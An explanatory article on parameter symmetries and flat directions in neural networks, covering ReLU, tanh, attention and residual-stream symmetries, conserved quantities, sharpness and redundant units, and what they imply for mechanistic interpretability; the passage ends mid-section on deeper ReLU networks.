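# What parameter symmetries and flat directions reveal about a neural network's internal computation

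## What does it mean for different weights to compute the same thing?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step until the function does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. For any setting of the weights in most common architectures, infinitely many other settings compute the same function, giving exactly the same output for every input. A parameter symmetry is a change of the weights that leaves the function unchanged.

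Robert Hecht-Nielsen described one of the simplest of these symmetries in 1990. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys how researchers have since used them to explain training behavior, average separately trained networks and compress large ones. More recently, researchers have hoped that the ways a trained network's weights can vary without changing what it computes can reveal something about the computation it has learned.

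### A network with two hidden units

Most networks consist of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. A hidden unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias, which also counts as a weight), and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. One such function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The hidden unit is "on" when the sum is positive and "off" when it is negative.

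A small example network has one input x, two hidden ReLU units and one output. Unit A computes ReLU(2x − 2), unit B computes ReLU(−x + 4), and the output is 3A + 2B. The network has six weights, counting the two biases. At x = 3, A is 4 and B is 1, so the output is 3·4 + 2·1 = 14.

Swapping the two units along with their weights changes the list of weights from (2, −2, 3, −1, 4, 2) to (−1, 4, 2, 2, −2, 3). This is a quite different point in weight space, but the output is the same two terms added in the other order. If we instead double A's incoming weight and bias and halve its outgoing weight, then at x = 3 A gives 8 instead of 4, but its contribution to the output is still 1.5·8 = 12.

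| Weights | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 3 | Output at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 3·ReLU(2x − 2) + 2·ReLU(−x + 4) | 8 | 14 | 24 |
| Units swapped: 2·ReLU(−x + 4) + 3·ReLU(2x − 2) | 8 | 14 | 24 |
| A rescaled: 1.5·ReLU(4x − 4) + 2·ReLU(−x + 4) | 8 | 14 | 24 |

The networks agree at every x. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) traces both changes to one property: swapping or rescaling before the ReLU gives the same result as swapping or rescaling after it. For rescaling, this means ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α. A negative α breaks the equation because it turns an "on" unit off. Any positive factor k works, not just 2, so A's three weights can be 2k, −2k and 3/k. Rescaling therefore produces an unbroken curve of equivalent networks, while swapping produces a separate copy elsewhere in weight space.

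The loss measures the network's error as a single number, such as the average squared difference between its outputs and the right answers. The loss landscape is the surface you get by plotting the loss above every setting of the weights. Curvature measures how sharply that surface bends as the weights move in a given direction. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and it is six by six for the two-unit network. The curvature in a direction v of unit length is vᵀHv.

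A small calculation illustrates zero curvature. If 14 is the right answer at x = 3, the squared error there starts at zero. Lowering A's outgoing weight from 3 to 2.7 raises the error to 1.44. A step a tenth as long, to 2.97, raises it to 0.0144, a hundredth as much, as in any ordinary curved direction. If the same two cuts are combined with increases of 10 per cent and 1 per cent, respectively, in the size of A's incoming weight and bias, the errors are 0.0144 and 0.00000144. The second error is a ten-thousandth of the first because the curvature in this combined direction is zero and only a fourth-power term remains.

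A flat direction is one in which the loss has zero or very small curvature. The direction in this example is also free, meaning that the weights can move some distance along it without changing the network's behaviour, provided they follow the curve (2k, −2k, 3/k) rather than its tangent line. At a minimum of the loss, every free direction is flat, but a flat direction may not be free. For example, the loss w⁴ has zero curvature at w = 0, but any move away from zero increases the loss.

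### Four relations between two networks

Two networks may have the same weights, the same function on all inputs, the same outputs on a given dataset, or the same loss on that dataset. Each of these guarantees the ones after it but not the ones before it.

The three rows of the table have different weights but compute the same function. Networks can also match on the data while computing different functions. Suppose every example in the data has x of 4 or more. Unit B is then always off on the data, so its outgoing weight could change from 2 to 200 without affecting any of those outputs. At x = 3, outside the data, the output would rise from 14 to 212. Ordinary training can also produce networks that match on the data but compute different functions. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained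 two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They found six distinct solutions in two families, which both solve the task but compute different functions.

Equal loss is the weakest sense in which two networks can compute the same thing. If the right answer is 10 on each of two examples, a network that outputs 11 and 10 has the same average squared error as one that outputs 10 and 11, even though their outputs differ on both examples.

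Such disagreement is normal between networks that differ only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With full-length training, the average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.15 percentage points, but the networks misclassified different images from run to run. They got one test image right in 36.2 per cent of runs and another in 60.7 per cent. They got both right in 21.83 per cent, almost exactly the 21.97 per cent expected if the two results were independent.

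*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in language models. It compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy at a given size was mostly consistent from run to run, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These are small models, and some of the disagreement may be guesswork on questions they find hard. Still, accuracy alone would not have shown this disagreement. More generally, *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that the share of inputs on which two classifiers disagree is at most the sum of their error rates, but can be as low as zero.

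Anyone who wants to study one particular network therefore needs a stricter measure than its training loss. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proposed the behavioural loss in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It compares a changed network's outputs with those of the original trained network instead of with the correct answers. It is the average squared distance between the two networks' outputs over the training data, so it is zero only if they agree on every training example. Two networks that have the same training loss but make different errors no longer count as the same. The behavioural loss would still miss the change from 2 to 200 in unit B, because it is also measured only on the training data.

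### Circuits, and why redundant weights get in the way

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network runs from its weights and internal activity. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The paper covers the transformer, the standard architecture of language models. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one), and every layer adds its output to that list. The running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens. Some of a head's weights determine which tokens it draws on, and the others determine what it carries across. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers are blocks of hidden units much like A and B, and they work on one token at a time.

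Researchers usually look for a circuit, a set of components or weights that together carry out an identifiable computation. Plausible explanations of what a component does are easy to invent, so researchers test them by intervening. In an ablation, they remove part of the network, or replace its output with zero or an average value, and see how the network's output changes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the proposed circuits could still do their tasks after the rest of the model was pruned away, and that ablating only the circuits badly damaged performance. Most of the weights in these models were zero, and their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar loss.

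If either of two attention heads can do a job, ablating one changes little, so each seems unimportant when tested alone. GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, has three main heads that supply the right person's name at the end of certain sentences, and eight documented backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating heads one at a time scores only 0.60 at finding the backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Measuring how much each head's importance grows after removing the three main heads scores 0.94.

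Even then, "backup" may be an overstatement. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), some of the apparent self-repair in this circuit comes from heads that already opposed each other before anything was removed. The replacement value also matters, because setting an activation to zero can point to different parts of the network than setting it to its average.

A more basic problem with redundant weights is that the numbers an investigator reads off are partly arbitrary. A's outgoing weight is 3 in one version of the two-unit network and 1.5 in another, and it could be 300, so its size alone doesn't show how much A matters. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that in an attention head, the matrix that reads information in and the matrix that writes it out affect the output only through their product, and infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product. Elhage and colleagues, setting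 aside the normalisation steps between layers, note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, doesn't change what the model does. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything.

*Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a statistician's online notebook, argues that symmetry undermines assigning meanings to single units. On this view, if unit 37 represents somebody's grandmother but an equivalent network has no such unit, then finding that representation in unit 37 was luck. The argument depends on being able to rotate units into one another. This is possible in the residual stream, where nothing non-linear intervenes, and inside attention heads, but not in general for ReLU units. Swapping and rescaling change a ReLU unit's index and the scale of its output, but unit A still switches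 on at x = 1 in every row of the table.

Redundant units weaken that defence. Theiss and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer and found that every function-preserving change they considered is some combination of adding, duplicating and rescaling features in the hidden activity, and the inverses of those operations. They compared networks by which inputs produce similar hidden activity, a standard method in both neuroscience and machine learning. Networks with exactly the same function could be almost uncorrelated by this measure, and networks with different functions could look alike. The ambiguity grows with the number of surplus units. Under suitable conditions, though, choosing the version with the smallest weights singles out one pattern of similarities, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the output.

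Two networks that compute the same function may use different algorithms, and none of the four relations above captures whether they share one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call sharing an algorithm "interpretive equivalence" and develop a way to estimate it without first describing the algorithm.

### Freedom from the architecture and freedom from learning

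An architectural symmetry is a parameter symmetry that holds at every weight setting of an architecture. Swapping A and B is one example, and rescaling either unit is another, since both are possible whatever values the six weights have. Formally, an architectural symmetry is an invertible map g on the weights such that f(x; gθ) = f(x; θ) for every input x and every weight setting θ. Because it holds for every θ, a researcher learns nothing about a particular network from it beyond the architecture. For example, finding that A can be rescaled shows only that A is a ReLU unit, which the researcher already knew.

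Other freedom exists only at some weight settings. Suppose training had given both units the incoming weight 2 and the bias −2, with outgoing weights 3 and 2. The output would then depend only on the sum of the outgoing weights, so 4 and 1 would work equally well, as would 10 and −5. The original weights don't allow this. Solution-specific degeneracy is this kind of freedom, which exists because of what the network has learned. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) makes the same distinction between "universal" and "accidental" symmetries, and gives duplicate units and permanently inactive ones as examples of the accidental kind. Even a single ReLU unit can have this freedom. Zhao and colleagues note that if its incoming weight is 0, its output is zero for every input whether the bias is 0 or −1, and no rescaling turns one of those biases into the other.

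The redundancy that hides a network's workings might also help to expose them. The original two-unit network has two free directions, one rescaling for each unit, as almost any network of that shape does. The version with duplicate units has at least one more, which is evidence that a single unit could replace two. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to find structure in this way on a larger scale. They draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics which predicts that training favours solutions with more freedom of this kind and that such solutions generalise better. The theory measures this freedom with a quantity called the learning coefficient. If the extra freedom comes from identifiable structure, such as units that always switch on together or groups of variables that barely interact, then finding it might lead researchers to that structure. Removing the extra freedom might also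 leave a description of the network with fewer connections to explain.

Some of the extra freedom, however, reflects the data more than the network's design. When every x in the data was 4 or more, unit B's outgoing weight was free, and a researcher who measured freedom on that data alone would have wrongly concluded that B was useless. B contributes to every output between x = 1 and x = 4, and it is the only unit that is on below x = 1.

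## Which symmetries does every network of a given architecture have?

To measure how much freedom to change the weights training has created, a researcher must first subtract the freedom that the architecture gives every network. For the usual building blocks, finding the architecture's contribution takes only a line or two of algebra. In most cases, two sets of weights act one after the other, and an opposite change to the second cancels a change to the first.

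### Hidden units

If activations are rows of numbers and each layer multiplies them by a matrix on the right, a layer of hidden units computes σ(xW₁ + b)W₂, where σ is the non-linear function. Suppose an invertible matrix G passes through σ, so that σ(zG) = σ(z)G′ for every z and some invertible G′. Replacing W₁ with W₁G, b with bG and W₂ with G′⁻¹W₂ then gives

σ(xW₁G + bG)G′⁻¹W₂ = σ(xW₁ + b)G′G′⁻¹W₂ = σ(xW₁ + b)W₂.

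Zhao and colleagues derive several of the known symmetries from this identity. The choice of σ determines which matrices G work. Without a non-linear function, every invertible G works. If σ applies the same function to each unit separately, G can be any reordering of the units. With ReLU, G can also be any positive rescaling, as in the two-unit network. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function common in older networks. It allows sign flips instead of rescaling, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For example, replacing a unit's contribution of 3·tanh(2x − 1) with −3·tanh(−2x + 1) leaves the network's output unchanged.

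Reordering hidden units or flipping their signs produces separate copies of a network with different weights but the same function, and it creates no flat directions. GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units in each MLP layer, and the number of ways to order them has more than 9,000 digits. These units use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Doubling z also changes that probability, so the output doesn't exactly double. Rescaling therefore changes the network's function, and only the reorderings remain as symmetries.

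Llama-style language models use gated MLPs, which have a rescaling symmetry. Each hidden unit multiplies a value by a gate that has passed through a non-linear function called SiLU. The layer computes (SiLU(xW_g) ⊙ xW_u)W_d, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that multiplying one unit's column of W_u by c and dividing its row of W_d by c leaves the output unchanged. This gives one free direction per hidden unit. The entry-by-entry product prevents a much larger symmetry, in which the hidden units could be rotated into one another. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses symmetries to find versions of a model that are easier to store at low precision, notes that the weights can't fully absorb such a rotation.

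If this catalogue is incomplete, a missing architectural symmetry could be mistaken for something the network had learned. Zhao and colleagues report proofs that, under known conditions, reorderings and sign flips are the only symmetries of tanh networks. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries unless two units switch on and off at the same boundary. Deeper ReLU networks can have further, hidden symmetries at some weight settings. In experiments, these hidden symmetries became less likely as layers got wider and more likely as networks got deeper. Most of the work covers only adjacent layers, so it could miss symmetries that act across distant ones.

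Automated searches might fill some of these gaps. One numerical study in the survey maps the weight settings equivalent to a given ReLU network, and it found structures besides the expected reorderings and rescalings. Comparing trained and random weights is also a simple check that needs no theory. An architectural symmetry holds at both, so a free direction that is missing at random weights is not architectural.

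### Attention heads

If each row of X holds one token, a head computes queries XW_Q and keys XW_K, and scores each pair of tokens with XW_QW_KᵀXᵀ. A softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For any invertible matrix S,

(W_QS)(W_KS⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_QSS⁻¹W_Kᵀ = W_QW_Kᵀ,

where S⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The two matrices can therefore change a great deal while the scores stay the same. The value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O, which determine what the head carries across, have the same freedom: (W_VT)(T⁻¹W_O) = W_VW_O for any invertible T. Reordering whole heads also changes nothing, since the layer adds up their outputs.

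Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, start from a theorem that these are the only symmetries of a basic attention layer if all the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same query-key product. Almost every weight setting meets both conditions. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that one head can be split into two with the same query-key product, one with a fraction α of the original value-output product and the other with 1 − α. The layer's output is the same for any α, so the second condition is needed to exclude this extra freedom.

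GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, each of dimension 64. S and T each have 64² = 4,096 entries that can vary independently, so each head has 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 free dimensions. The 144 heads have 1,179,648 in total, equal to about 4 per cent of the model's attention weights and 1 per cent of all its parameters. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, gives the general rule that with H heads of the usual size, the redundant share of the attention weights is 1/(2H), which is half for a single full-width head.

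Biases add a little to this count. A key bias shifts all the scores in a row by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift. Because the attention weights sum to 1, a value bias adds a constant to the head's output, which the layer's output bias can absorb. By Morrow's count, these biases add twice the model's width in free dimensions per layer, or 18,432 in total for GPT-2 small.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), now common in language models, removes most of the query-key freedom. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score for two tokens then depends on W_QRW_Kᵀ, where R is a rotation set by the distance between them. S cancels only if SRS⁻¹ = R for every distance, so S can rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates but can't mix different pairs. That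 leaves two free dimensions per pair, so a head of dimension 64 has 64 instead of 4,096. Tran and colleagues prove that no other query-key freedom remains and that the value-output freedom is unchanged. With RoPE, the heads of GPT-2 small would have 599,040 free dimensions, about half as many as without it. Position encodings that the model simply adds to its input, like the sinusoidal ones of the original transformer, don't affect the symmetries.

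Grouped-query attention reduces the freedom further. Several query heads share one key head and one value head, so they must also share one S and one T.

### The residual stream

Elhage and colleagues noted that rotating the residual stream, with matching changes to the weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, but they left out normalisation. Normalisation determines which rotations have this property and how the weights must change.

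RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent models, divides the stream x by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. A rotation R preserves the length of x, so normalising xR gives the normalised x times R. The gains break this symmetry because they scale different coordinates by different amounts, but they can be absorbed into the matrices that read from the stream. If g is the list of gains, we replace each reading matrix W with diag(g)W and set the gains to 1. We can then rotate the stream by changing every reading matrix W to RᵀW and every writing matrix W to WR, and the two changes cancel because RRᵀ = I. Token embeddings and output biases also write to the stream, so they are multiplied by R too. For a stream 768 numbers wide, these rotations have 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 free dimensions.

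*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) works out a more limited version, in which R only reorders coordinates or flips their signs. The paper also reports a test with biases added to the first layer of TinyLlama, a small language model. The outputs stayed the same only when those biases changed along with the matrices.

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling them, so the only rotations that remain symmetries are those that keep fixed the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Most of the rotational freedom remains, with 293,761 free dimensions at width 768. LayerNorm also adds a symmetry. Every read from the residual stream begins by removing the mean, so adding the same number to all the entries in one row of a matrix that writes to the stream doesn't change the network's output.

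Some apparent symmetries are only approximate. Normalisation would cancel a doubling of everything the model writes to the residual stream, but implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is not exact. Kim therefore leaves such cases out.

van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, compares the freedom in transformers to gauge invariance in particle physics, which is likewise a redundancy in the description and not in the thing described.

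### Which quantities survive

Architectural symmetries carry no information about what a network has learned, but they help rule out quantities that only seem to do so. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if a change that preserves the function alters a quantity, that quantity is a property of the parameterisation, not the model.

The angle between two queries fails this test. Suppose a head of dimension 2 produces the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, and the key (3, 2). The scores are 3 and 2. If S is the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the queries become (1, 1) and (0, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, and the key becomes (1, 2). The scores are still 3 and 2. Whether two queries point in similar directions is therefore not a fact about what the model computes, but which keys they match is. Yao and colleagues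 show that no fixed measure of angle is preserved for queries or keys, even with RoPE.

| Place in the network | Changes that preserve the function | What survives them |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units | Reordering, positive rescaling | The inputs on which each unit is on; products of incoming and outgoing weights |
| tanh units | Reordering, sign flips | Each unit's activity, up to sign |
| Gated MLP units | Reordering, rescaling of the value branch | Each unit's gate; products of value and output weights |
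| Queries and keys | Any invertible mixing | Attention scores; W_QW_Kᵀ |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | Rotating and rescaling each pair of coordinates | Each pair's share of W_QW_Kᵀ |
| Values and outputs | Any invertible mixing | W_VW_O |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains absorbed | Rotation | Lengths and angles, but no single coordinate |

Elhage and colleagues use the two products for attention heads to describe what a head does. ReLU units can't in general be rotated into one another, so they form a preferred basis. Zhao and colleagues report that Godfrey and colleagues (2022) used this to justify interpreting ReLU networks unit by unit, though it doesn't show that any particular unit has a simple meaning.

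Ignoring the rule can lead to mistakes. Researchers often rank attention heads by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, assuming that a larger gradient marks a more important head. If a head's query matrix is multiplied by c and its key matrix is divided by c, the query gradient is divided by c and the key gradient is multiplied by c. Kim proves that choosing c separately for each head can produce any ranking.

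Kim then rescaled heads in trained text classifiers, checked that the predictions stayed the same, and compared the rankings before and after. In the median of 66 single-layer tests, only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three. In the most extreme case, Kim pruned the 22 lowest-ranked heads from a sentiment classifier, using each ranking in turn. The two rankings disagreed about four of those heads, and the pruned models scored 50.92 and 94.84 per cent. Ranking heads by ablation gave the same top three in all 66 tests, because ablation measures changes in the outputs.

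These rescalings were deliberate. In eight public models, the query matrices were already similar in size to the key matrices, and the value matrices to the output matrices, so balancing each pair exactly took factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. But even the mildest rescaling Kim tried changed some of the rankings.

### Sharpness depends on the choice of weights

Rescaling a ReLU network also changes the curvature of its loss without changing its function. In the 2010s many researchers thought that flat minima, where the loss rises slowly in every direction, generalise better to new data than sharp ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that most definitions of flatness could not support this claim because of this rescaling.

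If a single ReLU unit has incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, both positive, and should output 1 when the input is 1, its squared error is (ab − 1)². This is zero wherever ab = 1. The Hessian there has rows (2b², 2) and (2, 2a²), and its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions, are 0 and 2(a² + b²). The larger eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is 4 when a = b = 1 and 200.02 when a = 0.1 and b = 10, although the unit computes the same function in both cases.

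Multiplying the incoming weights by α and dividing the outgoing ones by α turns the Hessian H into DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for each incoming weight and α for each outgoing one. As α approaches zero, the curvature along the incoming weights grows like 1/α². Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has equivalent minima that are arbitrarily sharp. In deep networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues of the Hessian large at once.

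Because D is invertible, DHD has the same rank as H, so the number of directions with exactly zero curvature stays the same. The sizes of the other curvatures change, so counting the eigenvalues below some small threshold, as a practical measure of flatness might, can give different answers for two copies of one network.

Dinh and colleagues show that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the low-loss region around every minimum has infinite volume, unless one of the weight matrices is all zeros. This is because the weights can be rescaled without limit while the loss stays the same. All such minima are therefore equally flat when flatness is measured by volume. A useful volume measure has to be restricted to a bounded region or based on how the volume changes as the permitted loss falls.

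Later researchers proposed measures of sharpness that rescaling can't change, but this invariance doesn't guarantee that they measure anything useful. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) studied mostly transformers and found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases sharper minima did better on data unlike the training data. However, Zhao and colleagues cite da Silva and colleagues (2025), who found a strong correlation after removing the continuous symmetries of transformers from the measure. The results may differ partly because the measures remove different symmetries, since correcting for the scale of individual weights doesn't correct for mixing inside an attention head.

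Any geometric measure of what a network has learned should therefore give the same value for every equivalent copy. We also need separate evidence that the value means something. For example, Kim found that balancing the paired matrices before taking gradients led to the same choice of heads in both copies of a model, but removing those heads could still damage the model.

### Conserved quantities

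In physics, Noether's theorem links continuous symmetries to conserved quantities. For example, a system whose laws don't change over time conserves energy. A similar link holds for gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the weights θ move continuously downhill on the loss L, following dθ/dt = −∇L.

For a ReLU unit, let w be the list of incoming weights, including the bias, and v the list of outgoing weights. Rescaling means that L(cw, v/c) is the same for every positive c. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

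w·∂L/∂w − v·∂L/∂v = 0.

During gradient flow, |w|² changes at the rate −2w·∂L/∂w and |v|² at the rate −2v·∂L/∂v. These rates are equal, so the difference Q = |w|² − |v|² never changes. For unit A in the two-unit network, Q is 2² + (−2)² − 3² = −1. In the version with doubled incoming and halved outgoing weights, Q is 29.75.

The query and key matrices obey a larger version of the same conservation law. If the loss depends on them only through W_QW_Kᵀ, gradient flow conserves every entry of W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K. For a head of dimension 64, this symmetric matrix has 2,080 independent entries, fewer than the 4,096 free dimensions. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that products of two matrices have no further independent conservation laws.

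These quantities reveal little about what a network computes. The two values of Q for unit A, for example, belong to networks that behave identically. Q only gives a position on the curve of equivalent weights, and under gradient flow the random starting weights determine that position. A conserved quantity for a solution-specific free direction would probably also give only a position among weights that compute the same thing.

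Conserved quantities help explain training. They appear in proofs of how fast networks converge, and Zhao and colleagues report that in small two-layer networks they correlate strongly with both convergence and the sharpness of the final minimum. The link with sharpness needs careful interpretation, however. In the one-unit example, Q is a² − b² and the sharpness at any minimum is exactly 2√(Q² + 4), so Q determines the sharpness even though the network computes the same function at every minimum.

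A stronger reply is that real training breaks these laws in a consistent direction. Weight decay shrinks all the weights at some rate λ, so the calculation above gives dQ/dt = −2λQ, and Q decays exponentially towards zero. According to Zhao and colleagues, Kunin and colleagues (2021) observed that a similar imbalance between layers also shrinks exponentially under large learning rates. Ziyin and colleagues (2023) proved that when the loss has a rescaling symmetry, the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small batches of data, biases training towards balanced solutions. This may help explain why Kim's public models were already close to balanced.

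Balance alone is only a choice among equivalent weights. Ziyin (2024) proved that rescaling, rotation and permutation symmetries each come with a structural constraint on the weights, which training tends to satisfy when weight decay or gradient noise is strong. For the symmetry that swaps two hidden units, the constraint is that the units are identical, since only then does the swap leave the weights unchanged. A network that satisfies this constraint has redundant units, so its weights can vary in more ways without changing the network's function than its architecture guarantees.

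## Which extra freedoms appear when a network has redundant parts?

Redundant parts give a network extra freedom, but an investigator usually has to infer the redundant parts from the extra freedom. A 1992 theorem justifies this inference for one simple family of networks. The inference fails for ReLU networks, where extra freedom can also come from units that are all needed.

### Tanh networks, where extra freedom proves redundancy

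A network with one input, one output and h hidden tanh units computes

f(x) = d + a₁·tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + a_h·tanh(b_h·x + c_h).

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if no network of this kind with fewer units computes f, then f determines all the weights, apart from the order and signs of the units. Farrugia-Roberts builds on this theorem in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023), and credits Kůrková and Kainen (1994), among others, with extending it to a broader class of non-linear functions. A minimal network with three hidden units has 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent weight settings, all isolated points. So if a network has even one free direction, a smaller network can compute the same function.

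The theorem also implies that a reducible network, meaning one with more units than its function needs, must contain at least one of the following: a unit whose outgoing weight is 0, a unit whose incoming weight is 0 and whose output is therefore constant, two units with the same incoming weight and bias, or two units whose incoming weights and biases are opposites. For example, in 3·tanh(2x − 1) + 2·tanh(−2x + 1), the second tanh is the negative of the first, so the sum is just tanh(2x − 1). Outgoing weights of 10 and 9 would give the same function.

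Farrugia-Roberts proved that the equivalent weight settings of a reducible network form one connected set. A path of straight segments joins any two of them, and the function stays the same along the path. The construction uses a spare unit, with all its weights at 0, as temporary storage. First, the spare unit's incoming weight and bias change to match those of another unit, which has no effect because the spare unit's outgoing weight is still 0. The two units are now duplicates, so the outgoing weight can move gradually from the old one to the new one. The old unit's incoming weight and bias then go to 0, and it becomes the spare. Swapping two units takes three of these moves, or nine segments. If at least half of the units are spare, seven segments can connect any two equivalent settings. Without a spare unit, the same swap is a jump between two separate points in weight space.

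Exact redundancy could matter in trained networks, even though random weights have zero probability of meeting any of the four conditions. Farrugia-Roberts argues that training doesn't pick weights at random and may favour solutions that need fewer units. A network that is only close to a reducible one also has directions in which its loss barely changes.

### Redundant ReLU units

A ReLU unit can be redundant in similar ways, but it can also be dead, meaning it never switches on. If the network's inputs can be any real numbers, a first-layer unit with a non-zero incoming weight switches on for some input. Later layers receive only the non-negative outputs of other ReLU units, so a unit in those layers never switches on if its incoming weights and bias are all negative.

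Ablating a unit doesn't change the network's output if the unit is dead or if its outgoing weights are all 0, but the two cases leave different weights free. The table lists the number of free directions for a unit with n incoming and m outgoing weights, and gives the total when n = m = 768. An ordinary unit has one free direction, which comes from rescaling.

| Why the unit is redundant | What can vary | What can't | Free directions | If n = m = 768 |
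|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never switches on | Outgoing weights, without limit; incoming weights and bias, as long as the unit stays off | – | n + m + 1 | 1,537 |
| Its outgoing weights are all 0 | Incoming weights and bias, without limit | Outgoing weights | n + 1 | 769 |
| Its incoming weights are all 0 and its bias is positive | Bias and outgoing weights, if the next layer's biases compensate | Incoming weights | m + 1 | 769 |
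| Its incoming weights and bias are a positive multiple of another unit's | The split of the outgoing weights between the two units; the scale of each unit | The boundary at which both switch on | m + 2 for the pair | 770 |

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) found in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that a dead unit in a network of constant width n adds 2n free directions beyond rescaling, which agrees with the first row.

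### ReLU units that are free but not redundant

ReLU satisfies the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so a unit and its mirror image differ only by a linear function. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proves that in networks with one hidden layer, this identity is the only source of symmetry besides reordering, rescaling and the kinds of redundancy in the last three rows of the table.

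The identity can reverse the inputs on which a unit is on. For example, these two networks compute the same function:

ReLU(x − 3) + ReLU(−x + 1) and ReLU(−x + 3) + ReLU(x − 1) − 2.

Between x = 1 and x = 3, both units are off in the first network and both are on in the second. Units can be flipped this way only if the products of their incoming and outgoing weights add up to exactly zero. In the earlier two-unit network, 3·ReLU(2x − 2) + 2·ReLU(−x + 4), the products are 6 and −2, so no flip is possible.

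Ramakrishnan gives a three-unit example of the same flip as a counterexample to a lemma in Grigsby and colleagues' paper. The lemma stated geometric conditions that were supposed to rule out any symmetry beyond reordering and rescaling.

The identity can also create a free direction in a network with no unit to spare. Two ReLU units can compute the function f(x) = x as

ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(t − x) + t

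for any value of t. No single ReLU unit can compute it, because its output is constant on one side of its switching point. Sussmann's inference from freedom to redundancy therefore already fails for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, although only at special weight settings.

With more hidden layers, extra freedom can appear without a coincidence. Suppose a first unit computes u = ReLU(x) and a second computes ReLU(u − 1), so that the output is ReLU(x − 1). If we raise the first unit's bias by t and lower the second's by t, the first unit switches on at −t instead of 0. The output stays the same for any t above −1, because the second unit is still off at that point. Both units are necessary in this architecture, though a network with one hidden layer could compute the same function.

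*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves a general version of this for networks with two hidden layers. For almost all weights, the network's function determines a first-layer unit's switching boundary if at least one second-layer unit is on somewhere along that boundary. Otherwise the boundary can be hidden. The paper also constructs networks in which each pair of consecutive layers, taken alone, has only the usual symmetries, but the whole network has more, so a search that examines the layers one pair at a time would miss the extra symmetries.

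Flips become easier in deeper networks too, because a unit that is always on can absorb the leftover linear term. If u is never negative, then

ReLU(u − 3) + 2·ReLU(u + 1) = ReLU(3 − u) + 3·ReLU(u + 1) − 4.

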